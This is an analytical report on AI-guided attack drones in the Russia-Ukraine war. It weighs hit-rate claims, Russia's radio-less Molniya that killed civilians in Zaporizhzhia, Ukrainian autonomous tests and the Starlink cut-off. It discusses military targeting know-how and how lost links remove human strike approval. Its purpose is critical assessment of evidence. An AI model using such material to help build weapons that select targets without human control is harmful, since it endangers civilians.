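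CSIS adds camouflage and decoys to the causes of failure, along with fog, rain, snow and darkness, which weaken both ordinary and infrared cameras. Some failures have more to do with flight control than with what the camera can detect. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions reports that the Hornet, a larger fixed-wing attack drone, missed because its automatic lock ignored small obstacles or restricted its manoeuvres too much. The Hornet carries daytime cameras, although Russian reports of an experimental thermal camera began to appear in early spring 2026.

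Even with a good lock, terminal guidance is imprecise. Operators told CSIS that they expect the drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily where the armour is thin. A skilled pilot with a working link can choose the spot. The software may therefore raise the number of hits while lowering the damage each hit does, and a hit rate would reflect only the increase in hits.

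### Before and after

In the best-known comparison, CSIS puts the success rate at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it, and says that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but that is true only if the earlier rate was about 20%, since a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold.

The size of the gain depends mostly on which pilots are used as the baseline. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. A success rate of 70 to 80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the skilled pilots. Besides countering jamming, the software replaces a difficult manual skill, compensates for a video delay of two to three seconds, and keeps the drone flying when a hill blocks the signal. CSIS's figures do not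 separate these effects, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from countering jamming.

Based on Jajcay's tally, his team's hit rate would have been about 68% if software or fibre had saved every sortie lost to radio trouble, and 84% if duds also counted as hits. By this rough estimate, a good team could reach 70 to 80%, but only if the software saves nearly every drone with radio trouble and duds count as hits, or if the software also prevents ordinary misses.

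The 80% figure also predates most of the evidence for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a 2024 Reuters report, quotes a Ukrainian official who put most FPV hit rates at 30 to 50%, and as low as 10% for new pilots. The official predicted that AI would raise them to about 80%. CSIS's numbers are so similar that some may come from the same official estimates.

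In the same report, the chief operating officer of NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker of targeting software, said that jamming around valuable targets often made it impossible to confirm a strike by video. He could confirm strikes on three tanks and many supply targets, when his company had sold more than 15,000 copies of its software. This problem affects every hit rate for terminal guidance. The pilot has usually lost video by the time the software is needed, so unless another drone is watching, nobody knows whether the attack worked.

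### Results for named systems

The published results for individual systems come from buyers, sellers, critics and the enemy, and none includes a measurement of how heavy the jamming was.

| System | Result | Who reported it | Flights | Failed launches counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1, trials | All hit | Test data, tester not named | 10 | Not stated |
| TFL-1, combat | About 50% hit | Ukrainian brigade that bought it | 20 | Not stated |
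| Bumblebee | Over 70% direct hits | Sales pamphlet | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hornet | Above 80% success | Russian Telegram channel | Not stated | Almost certainly not |
| HX-2, hits | 36% hit | Ukrainian document sent to Germany | 14 | Not stated |
| HX-2, launches | 25% took off | Bloomberg, on a Ukrainian unit's tests | Not stated | Yes, this is the launch rate |

Only the TFL-1 figures allow a comparison between trials and combat. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports the ten successful trial launches. The Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules and had a success rate of about 50% in its first 20 combat uses. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reports that a soldier involved in the trials said the module could track a moving target from 400 metres. A fall from 100% to about 50% is to be expected outside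 the test range, but 20 uses is a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 27 to 73%.

Fifty per cent would still be a good result for a new pilot, and it is slightly above the 43% that Jajcay's team achieved without such a module. Claims from 2026 are larger and vaguer. Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, reports that in April The Fourth Law and a partner company said adding TFL-1 to the partner's UB60D drone made it two to four times more effective. If "effective" means hits per drone, a fourfold gain is possible only when the drone without TFL-1 hits at most 25% of the time.

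The module would be worth buying even with much weaker results. At $100, it adds a fifth to the cost of a $500 drone, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the number of hits by more than a fifth. For Jajcay's team, it would have paid for itself if it had saved about a third of the sorties lost to radio trouble. Fibre-optic control would have raised the team's cost per hit.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is behind both the Hornet and the Bumblebee, a small attack drone. His company has used several names, including Swift Beat and Perennial Autonomy. A New York Times investigation by C.J. Chivers, which DroneXL summarises, reported the Bumblebee's success rate of over 70%, but the figure comes from sales material. It deserves about as much weight as the claim by Shield AI's president, in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, that munitions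 with his company's software hit at least 75% of the time in real conflicts.

*How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a translated France 24 report on Modern Ghana, takes the Hornet's "above 80%" figure from a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. Russians have no reason to advertise an American product, so the figure is more interesting than one from a sales pamphlet. But Russian military bloggers are also angry about their own side's jammers, and a high figure supports their complaints. They also see mainly the Hornets that arrive, so their count would leave out drones that fell off the catapult or crashed on the Ukrainian side.

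The evidence that the Hornet has done damage is better than the evidence for any hit rate. One Russian blogger admitted that it had "seriously disrupted" supplies. France 24 examined 13 strike videos from Ukrainian units and placed nine of the strikes more than 80 kilometres behind the front, although units choose which videos to publish.

Helsing's HX-2, a German fixed-wing attack drone, has the worst published results and has received the most scrutiny. Militarnyi's *WELT* relays a report in the German newspaper Die Welt about a Ukrainian document that recorded hits in 5 of 14 cases. Bloomberg had earlier reported that only a quarter of the HX-2s in one set of front-line tests took off. If the 14 cases were all successful launches and the two sets of tests were comparable, about 9 of every 100 drones that crews tried to launch would have hit their targets. Nobody has shown that these assumptions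 hold, but the example shows how much a hit rate can overstate a drone's effectiveness when it leaves out failed launches.

Accounts of the causes differ. Die Welt blames unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets, and rigid touch controls that forced pilots into risky manoeuvres. It found that Russian air defences played little part. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the same 36% to Russian jamming. The two explanations overlap, because jamming makes video unstable. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) adds that three of Bloomberg's sources said jamming near the front cut the link between the HX-2 and its operators. Jamming can prevent an attack even by a drone with excellent terminal guidance, because the software cannot finish the attack until a pilot has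 confirmed the target.

Helsing rejects much of this. According to Kyiv Post, the company told Bloomberg that it did not know of the German government presentation behind the story, denied that many drones failed at take-off, and said it was confident of "high hit rates on the battlefield". Germany's defence ministry said that its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation. In *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, Chomsky reports the company's claim that Ukraine wanted more of the drones, whereas Bloomberg had reported a pause.

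For DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), an outside reporter later joined an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk on a day the crew had chosen for its clear weather. The motor did not start on the first attempt. The drone took off on the second, but the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew aborted the test. On the next deployment, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck, and a reconnaissance drone's video confirmed it. The crew's commander said that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare.

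Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown enough at the front for a fundamental assessment. That is reasonable, since 14 flights are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from 13 to 65%, but it also undermines the company's confidence in January. The unit's senior sergeant said that Helsing's simpler HF-1 had also begun badly and now hits more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. These samples cannot show whether TFL-1 or the HX-2 is more accurate.

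### How many drones have it

CSIS counts 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine built in 2024, or only 0.5%. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), cautioned that the real number might be much higher, and NORDA's 15,000 sales support her view.

Bondar estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, about a million aircraft. Breaking Defense expected this to increase killing power twelvefold, which looks far too high. If half of a fleet becomes three to four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet makes only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. Bondar's estimate also describes what the military wanted, and in 2025 ISW found that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

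Sources for 2026 describe the use of terminal guidance but give no percentage. In August Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, said that a large part of modern Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. NPR found in October that dozens of units were using The Fourth Law's drone. Both accounts are consistent with a share well above 0.5%, but neither shows that Ukraine reached half. Zhluktenko's "modern" may exclude many cheap drones, and NPR's count of units doesn't show how many modules each unit has. Price is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a million modules at $100 each would cost $100 million.

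### The last human decision

In an ordinary terminal-guidance attack, a person chooses the target, but if the link fails after lock-on, nobody can change that choice. If a supposed truck turns out to be an ambulance, or soldiers beside it surrender, the drone will still dive. An HX-2 crew told DW that the drone's software cannot detect whether another drone has already destroyed the target.

While the link lasts, the operator has more control, but how much varies by system. CSIS reports that Ukrainian practice lets operators override autonomous functions. For VGI-9, it describes only small corrections with the right-hand stick to improve the point of impact. A pilot might be able to use these to miss on purpose, but CSIS does not describe a separate cancel command. With the HX-2, the software proposes a target and the pilot confirms it, then the drone flies on by itself. The crew that DW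 watched called off their flight before that point. In NPR's account of the TFL-1 test, the pilot lets go of the stick, and NPR does not mention a way to retake control.

The point at which a human makes the last decision is least clear for the Hornet. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, cites the German newspaper Bild as reporting that the drone highlights targets and an operator approves the strike over Starlink. Zhluktenko agrees that the operator chooses, but says the satellite link can drop out in a steep dive, and the drone then finishes the attack using its target lock. At the Hornet's top speed of 200 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take nine seconds.

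George Barros of ISW gave France 24 a different account, saying that the Hornet can select a target independently, even without a connection to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI remains unclear. The manufacturer declined to comment. Both accounts could be true if the drone requires human approval when it has a link and strikes without approval when it does not. In that case, Russian jamming that cut the link would also remove the requirement for human approval. The same question applies to the Bumblebee, which the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports can work with or without a pilot.

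Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. Valle (2026), in the Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes full autonomy as perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable for the military. A commander might agree, because a drone that picks its own targets can be wasted on a decoy or a wreck, or attack its own side.

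CSIS found a broad consensus among Ukrainian commanders for as much autonomy as is useful, with human input limited to the decision to engage. One reason besides jamming is manpower. Mykyta Rozhkov of the company Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that autonomy lets one operator control more drones at once, which matters to the army with fewer soldiers. That advantage shrinks if a person has to study and approve every target.

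The manufacturers' plans go beyond the commanders' consensus. Terminal guidance is the first of five steps on The Fourth Law's road map, and later steps include automatic targeting and sentry drones that would take off by themselves to meet incoming aircraft. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, insists that its drones are "just sort of calculators", and its test team says that humans select the targets. In October 2026 LB.ua headlined an interview with the company's communications director "it is no longer possible to stop the development". Companies that sell autonomy have an interest in presenting it as inevitable, but President Zelensky has given a similar warning. According to NPR, he thinks that AI may be taking the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

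Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, told CSIS it hopes to remove the pilot. Crews would load a mission into the drone before take-off, and the drone would search a set zone and attack what it found there without any communication.

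## Examined wreckage: drones that carry no radio link

A Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainians who examined the wreckage say it had no communication link of any kind. It was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type that Russia also flies by radio and by fibre-optic cable. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from a New York Times report that August, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

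### The strike of 6 July

The drone came down in the afternoon near a petrol station. That day the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said it had hit the station's grounds, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy, according to Prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In later accounts, Kramer writes that the drone instead crashed into a wall on its way to the station, and The Insider adds that it had failed to get round a nearby building.

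The Russian crew had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, its software was supposed to pick the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing such drones on petrol station pumps and tanks in the city, and on military recruitment centres.

### The forensic case

Ukrainian air defence commanders first suspected that the drones were flying themselves because the wrecks contained small Nvidia computers but no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted anything.

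Neither radio silence nor a missing antenna is enough by itself to show that a Molniya flew autonomously. A fibre-optic Molniya would also be silent and have no antenna, although its wreck would contain a spool. A drone that only receives commands doesn't transmit either, and an explosion can easily destroy a small antenna. Some of the Molniyas failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and in those a missing antenna is much stronger evidence.

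The computer was a Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and can run a neural network on camera images during flight. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that it "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. With this computer, the drone could have run such software, but a drone might carry the same computer just to navigate, or to follow a target that a pilot had picked.

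The files on the computer are better evidence. Ukrainian officials say the files were unencrypted, so investigators could view the stored terrain images that the drone used to navigate. A drone could use such images to reach a petrol station without being able to recognise a propane tank. The evidence for target selection is the code, which the officials say listed the types of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

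Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist, says these drones usually run YOLOv5, an object-detection network. It draws boxes around the things it recognises in an image and gives each box a label from a fixed list and a confidence score. Separate code then has to set which labels count as targets and how high the score must be. The labels alone therefore don't show what a drone is meant to attack, because a network might also recognise rivers or roads to help it navigate. The Ukrainians say they read instructions about what to attack as well as labels.

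| Finding | Who reported it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas | Ukrainian investigators | Reporters saw two other wrecks |
| No transmissions from the group | Ukrainian side | None so far |
| Jetson Orin computer | Ukrainian investigators | Nvidia recognised it in photographs of the two other wrecks |
| Stored images of terrain | Ukrainian officials | None so far |
| Code listing target types | Ukrainian officials | None so far |

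Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not mention the wreckage of the fatal drone. The accounts also differ on where the readable computer came from. Kramer says it came from the drone used in the Zaporizhzhia attack, while The Insider describes computers from the wreckage of other drones. If the files came from another Molniya, the account of the fatal one depends on the two drones being alike. They probably were, since Ukraine had found the same combination of camera, computer and missing antenna before 6 July.

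Everyone who has described the code in public is Ukrainian, and Ukraine has good reason to publicise the case because it wants the West to stop Nvidia's products from reaching Russian factories. Russia has not acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Farge, writing for Reuters in September, noted that the agency had not independently verified the reports. *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of a New York Times article, reports that Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that examines captured weapons, found AI-enhanced weapons among downed Russian drones. This is some outside evidence for the general trend, but it doesn't confirm what the Zaporizhzhia code contained.

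The hardware is therefore well established. The claim about target selection is probably true, but it rests on one side's reading of files that outsiders have not checked. The claim is technically plausible, since the computer is cheap and anyone can download object-detection software.

### What people decided and what the software decided

People chose the petrol station, loaded the route images and decided which kinds of object the network should learn to recognise. The software steered the drone and chose the object at the station. In the terms used so far, this is autonomous target selection within very narrow limits.

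The software may never have chosen the propane tanks as a target. "Most likely propane tanks" seems to be inferred from the list of target types, not from a record of the flight. The drone hit a wall before it reached the tanks, possibly before it had recognised anything. The three people died because it failed to get past a building, and there is no evidence that its software targeted them. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall or the people in time, although piloted drones also hit obstacles.

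Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Their accounts of how it worked seem compatible, because Minaiev was talking about the last choice before impact and Kushnikov about everything people had decided before take-off.

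The term "fully autonomous" obscures this distinction. It is especially unreliable in Ukraine, because CSIS found that no law or policy there defines autonomy and that the military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". CSIS itself calls a system autonomous only if it can decide how to achieve a goal. By that standard, the Molniya was partly autonomous at best, since its route came from stored images and its possible targets from a list.

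It is more useful to ask how much of the choice of target the crew left to the software at launch. With a missile that flies to fixed coordinates, they leave none of it, and with terminal guidance the pilot has already picked the truck or tank. At Zaporizhzhia, the crew left the software to select which object to hit at one petrol station. If they had sent the same drone, with the same hardware, to search a whole district for propane tanks, they would have left it far more of the choice. An investigator with only the wreck's parts could not tell those two missions apart.

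Some later accounts claim more than the evidence supports. People selected the petrol station as the target, and the drone missed it, but OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the drone independently selected and struck the station. Global Issues' *AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was "horrified" by the deaths, but like Farge it dates them to August, which is when the New York Times published its story. These accounts repeat the Ukrainian findings and add no evidence.

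### From the Lancet to the Molniya

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates Russia's first use of image recognition on an attack drone, the Lancet-3, to mid or late 2023. In June 2025 the institute judged that such drones still relied on people to distinguish targets.

The V2U is the closest relative of the AI-equipped Molniya. *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* (Khomenko, 2025) describes what appears to be this aircraft. It first appeared in a few strikes on Sumy in February 2025, and later on several parts of the front. Beskrestnov believes that Russia used the V2U to train the neural network it has now moved to the Molniya.

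In 2025, Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov said that a new version of the Shahed, Russia's long-range attack drone, carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and could identify targets on its own. He called it a "digital predator", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. But in July 2026 Beskrestnov still described fully automated Shaheds as only a matter of time, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). If Beskrestnov was right, Klochkov had inferred too much from the computer in the wreckage.

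Ukraine says Russia began testing the AI-equipped Molniya in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. On 1 July Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya carrying only a camera and a computer had attacked an important site. He had seen identical equipment in the V2U and called the find "a bad sign", according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026). Two days later 24 Kanal quoted him as saying that Russia had begun using these drones on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia.

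Published accounts give two dates for the first interception. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports Governor Fedorov's announcement of the first confirmed interception, which a later article from the same outlet dates to 9 July. But sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) had reported on 8 July that the first interceptions took place in late June. The 9 July date seems to be when the news spread, so Ukrainian crews probably shot down some of these drones before Beskrestnov announced their existence, perhaps without knowing what they had hit.

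Russia may be using autonomous Molniyas on a "mass scale," but the launches reported around Zaporizhzhia would be few compared with its total Molniya losses. According to sUAS News, Russia typically launched up to ten of the new drones there at various times of day. If that means ten a day, it comes to about 300 a month. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds every month, so the autonomous ones around Zaporizhzhia would equal about 1% of that number, though ten a day would still be a lot for an experiment. Euromaidan Press applies the figure of ten a day to ordinary Molniyas as well, which would make the autonomous share even smaller. Beskrestnov said the new version had appeared on all fronts, but he gave no count for the other fronts.

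Piloted Molniyas remained in use. On 14 July a Molniya hit a moving Peugeot in Kharkiv region and killed its 61-year-old driver. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road* (2026) infers from the precise hit that someone was steering the drone live. That is plausible, but terminal guidance can also follow a moving car. An antenna in the wreck would show that the drone had a radio, but not whether a pilot was still in control at the end.

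Later finds have revealed more about parts than about behaviour. On 12 August Ukrainian military intelligence reported a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The Insider says that, according to its markings, the computer was made in March 2025, well after the West had restricted such exports. Nvidia says it does not sell the computer in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. In early September Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) reported that Molniyas find and hit targets by themselves. Lenta is a Russian news site, but its source was again Beskrestnov, via a Telegram channel, so the report is not independent confirmation from the Russian side.

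Moroziuk (2026), in *Very difficult to defeat*, reports that the long-range drones that Russia links by mesh radio now carry cameras for precise strikes on Kyiv. Unlike the crew of an AI-equipped Molniya, their operators therefore have a live picture.

### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has also tested autonomous target selection, but there is much less public evidence of it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. According to the claim, which became public on 10 June 2026, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications around the middle of 2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final choice.

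Kokhanovskyy called this "Terminator mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." He expected everything the drones found in the chosen area to die. That leaves much more to the software than choosing between objects at one petrol station. He said his company had not repeated the trial.

The Ukrainian government, whose official position is that a person must decide on every strike, has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and may gain from a reputation for advanced ones, although the test would be an awkward claim to invent. The drones sent back no video, and Small Wars Journal warns that weapons of this kind leave few operator logs or recordings to check. The side under attack may well have the best evidence, because it collects the wreckage.

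In an interview at the end of July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, confirmed a later programme for a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukraine had tested the drone in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not put it into mass production. Fedorov's account is a fairly direct admission from someone in a position to know, although he is a committed advocate of robotic warfare and named an AI weapon under test in Ukraine as the kind of project he might join in private business.

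Meduza found no reports of deaths from the Crimean tests. Gizmodo restates this as tests "with no civilian casualties", which is a stronger claim. Outsiders cannot easily investigate a strike in occupied Crimea.

### What wreckage leaves out

Investigators cannot work out a success rate from wreckage, because a drone that explodes as intended leaves little to examine and Ukraine cannot collect one that gets lost over Russian-held ground. The intact Molniyas come from a small group that reached Ukrainian territory and then failed to detonate. Nobody has published how many drones Russia launched for each one that reached the right place, or how many of the drones that got there recognised the right object.

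Beskrestnov also says that the Molniya he examined had a separate circuit that sets off the charge when someone opens the top cover. Such devices destroy evidence and make every examination dangerous. The builders still left the files unencrypted, perhaps because they relied on the charge to protect the data or didn't bother with encryption on an experimental model.

If the Ukrainians recovered the trained network along with the code, they could test part of its performance by showing it thousands of pictures of petrol stations, water tanks, lorries and people and counting how often it mistook one for another. The test would be especially useful if the network learned from simulated scenes, as Kushnikov's remark about virtual reality suggests, because such a network can do worse on real ones. No such results have appeared. They would not give a hit rate, because hitting a target also depends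 on steering around obstacles, and on 6 July the drone failed to get round a building.

Intent is even harder to establish from wreckage. If the code lists propane tanks as targets, somebody wanted the drone to hit them, but the code doesn't show why. Kramer writes that the reason for choosing these targets is unclear. Russia may have wanted to destroy fuel or terrorise the city, or it may have chosen the tanks because their large size and standard shape make them an easy test for a camera. The reason matters for Russia's legal duties towards civilians, and evidence of it would have to come from orders, intercepted conversations or prisoners.

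The undetonated drones may have had faulty fuses, or they may have been programmed, as a safeguard, to disarm themselves if they found no target. The two might look much the same in the wreckage, and the Ukrainian officials who showed it to reporters did not say which had happened. An ordinary lost-link rule could not serve as a safeguard, because these drones have no radio link to lose.

### Beyond the reach of both sides

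A Molniya with no receiver cannot take orders in flight, including false ones. Beskrestnov told NV that these drones have no control channel or satellite navigation and that electronic warfare can do nothing against them. An intruder, human or machine, would have to deceive the camera or reach the drone before launch. The drone's own crew cannot recall it after take-off. NV gives the range as 50 to 60 kilometres. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a 50-kilometre flight lasts half an hour.

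The six drones in the 6 July group could not warn each other by radio either. If their software worked the same way and their crews had given them the same station, they could all have targeted the same tank.

Defenders have to shoot such drones down, and they get less warning than before. 24 Kanal reports that Ukrainian detectors of drone radio signals do not work against the new Molniya. Euromaidan Press adds that it shows up poorly on radar and gives off little heat, so defenders may not notice it until it is almost overhead. Police, National Guard and air defence crews brought some down over Zaporizhzhia with small interceptor drones made by the Ukrainian company General Cherry. The company's interceptors had shot down 43% of all the Molniyas that Ukraine downed in March 2026. General Cherry released video of the interception while it was competing for American orders. Neither the company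 nor the crews said how many of the new Molniyas got through.

A Russian crew that changed its mind after launch would have to find and shoot down its own drone, just as the Ukrainian defenders would. By then the drone would be over Ukrainian territory, where the defenders could see it better than the crew could.

Ukrainian investigators found the terrain images and the list of targets unencrypted on the drone's computer, so an intruder with access to it before launch could have read them. The intruder might also have been able to change them unnoticed if the drone doesn't check that its files are genuine before take-off. Nobody has reported finding such a check.

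## Incident reports: drones seized, misled or switched off from outside

Most connected drones depend on equipment that their crews do not own, such as satellites and update servers. Outsiders have interfered with drones through both, and through the radio link. Some incidents ended in denial, where the drone or its crew lost something needed for the mission. Others ended in misdirection, where the drone flew to the wrong place, and a few may have ended with an outsider in control. The best-documented case of denial involved thousands of satellite terminals. Claims that an outsider took control are much rarer, concern one aircraft at a time and are hard to verify.

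### The Starlink cut-off of February 2026

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Russia. Russian troops in occupied Ukraine used terminals brought in through third countries and registered to front men (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). At first the terminals mainly provided internet access and relayed drone video, but by the end of 2025 Russian units had mounted them on drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the lines. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that Rubicon, the elite drone unit, used video-guided drones to hit moving vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, Ukraine's main supply route in the western Donbas.

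Reports of Russian forces using Starlink terminals had circulated since 2024. Ukraine and SpaceX probably held back from cutting them off because Ukrainian forces had many more unverified terminals than the Russians did, according to Meduza (2026). Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals by the autumn of 2025, and only half of them had come through official channels, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukrainian drone operations.

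At the end of January 2026, SpaceX began disconnecting Starlink terminals that moved faster than roughly 75 to 90 kilometres an hour. According to The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*, this was just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones that carried them. SpaceX then disconnected every terminal that was not on a whitelist set by the Ukrainian government. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, the Cabinet of Ministers adopted the resolution on the whitelist and the ministry carried it out with SpaceX. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, dates the cut-off to 5 February.

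The ministry told the terminals apart by asking owners for the number on the box, the terminal's identifier and the customer's account number, according to its guide *Countering russian drones*. Military communications officers entered these details in DELTA, the army's battlefield data system. Civilians had to bring an identity document and taxpayer number to a government office. The ministry updated the list daily, and some Ukrainian units lost service because they had not yet registered.

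The list records who registered a terminal, which is not always the person using it. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU has exposed two russian collaborators* describes two people in Kyiv who registered 76 terminals for Russian intelligence, using forged passports and help from a post office employee. The service says it has disabled all 76. The speed limit partly made up for this weakness, because even an approved terminal was supposed to work only when stationary or moving slowly.

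### What stopped working

Russian command posts lost much of their live drone video, and units lost a convenient way to talk to one another. Andrey Medvedev, a Moscow politician and state broadcasting executive, wrote of "a hellish mess". Serhii Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said that Russian assaults had stopped in many areas. The pro-Ukrainian partisan group Atesh claimed that a communications breakdown led Russian troops to kill 12 of their own men, but The War Zone could not verify the claim.

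The two sides rarely agree so closely, so it is safe to say that the cut-off hurt. It is less clear that it stopped the Russian army. OSW noted worse Russian communications but, in the same report, recorded Russian gains in Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk. One explanation, given by Post (2026) in *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*, is that Russia's small, dispersed assaults hardly needed Starlink and its many fibre-optic drones did not use it at all. A Ukrainian deputy battalion commander told Post that Russian pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept.

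Nobody has published a count of the drones affected. Euromaidan Press writes of thousands of Russian terminals, but most were probably on the ground. However, blocking one terminal could have cut off a whole group of drones. Post describes groups of Shaheds in which a single drone received orders through Starlink and passed them to the others by mesh radio.

### How Russian units adapted

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026) describes a fake registration service that Ukrainians ran to collect details from Russian soldiers who wanted their disconnected terminals back online. The Ukrainians passed the data to Serhiy Sternenko, an adviser to the defence ministry. In this case, trying to restore the link did the soldiers more harm than losing it.

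Other units looked for a different link, and each one changed who could cut it off:

- Mesh radio has no outside provider, but it can be jammed. Drones also send so much data that it quickly overloads a small network.
- SIM cards from Ukrainian mobile operators had long been the usual alternative to Starlink on Shaheds. They leave the link in the hands of companies under Ukrainian law, and the defence ministry was reportedly considering compulsory registration.
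- Rassvet, Russia's planned satellite network, would put the switch in Moscow. In February it had 16 finished satellites, all still on the ground.

In June, 24 Kanal's *Потеря Starlink для россиян играет на руку Украине* reported ISW's assessment that Russian forces had changed their drone tactics but were still struggling to adapt under constant Ukrainian strikes. By November, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). If that is right, Russia took about nine months to begin replacing a service that SpaceX had withdrawn in a few days.

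### Ukraine loses the same link

Ukraine had already lost Starlink once by accident, when the service went down worldwide for about two and a half hours on the night of 24 July 2025. Protz (2025), in *Starlink back online overnight*, quotes a SpaceX vice president who blamed a failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network." Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that Ukrainian crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. An unnamed drone commander cited by Polskie Radio said that his unit had postponed several missions. Neither account gives the number of drones that crashed or missed, and many attack drones would have been using ordinary radio links, which the outage did not affect.

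The next interruption was deliberate, by most accounts. By 2026 Ukraine was flying many of its mid-range strike drones through Starshield, the military version of Starlink, whose accounts were exempt from the speed limit. On the night of 14 October those drones began losing their connections too. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports cut-offs at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, with at least three units losing contact at 75. The latter speed is about the limit SpaceX had imposed on ordinary terminals after the Russian cut-off, which suggests that somebody had withdrawn the exemption. Kirill Lyukov, head of unmanned technologies at the Serhiy Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that he did not rule out a software fault.

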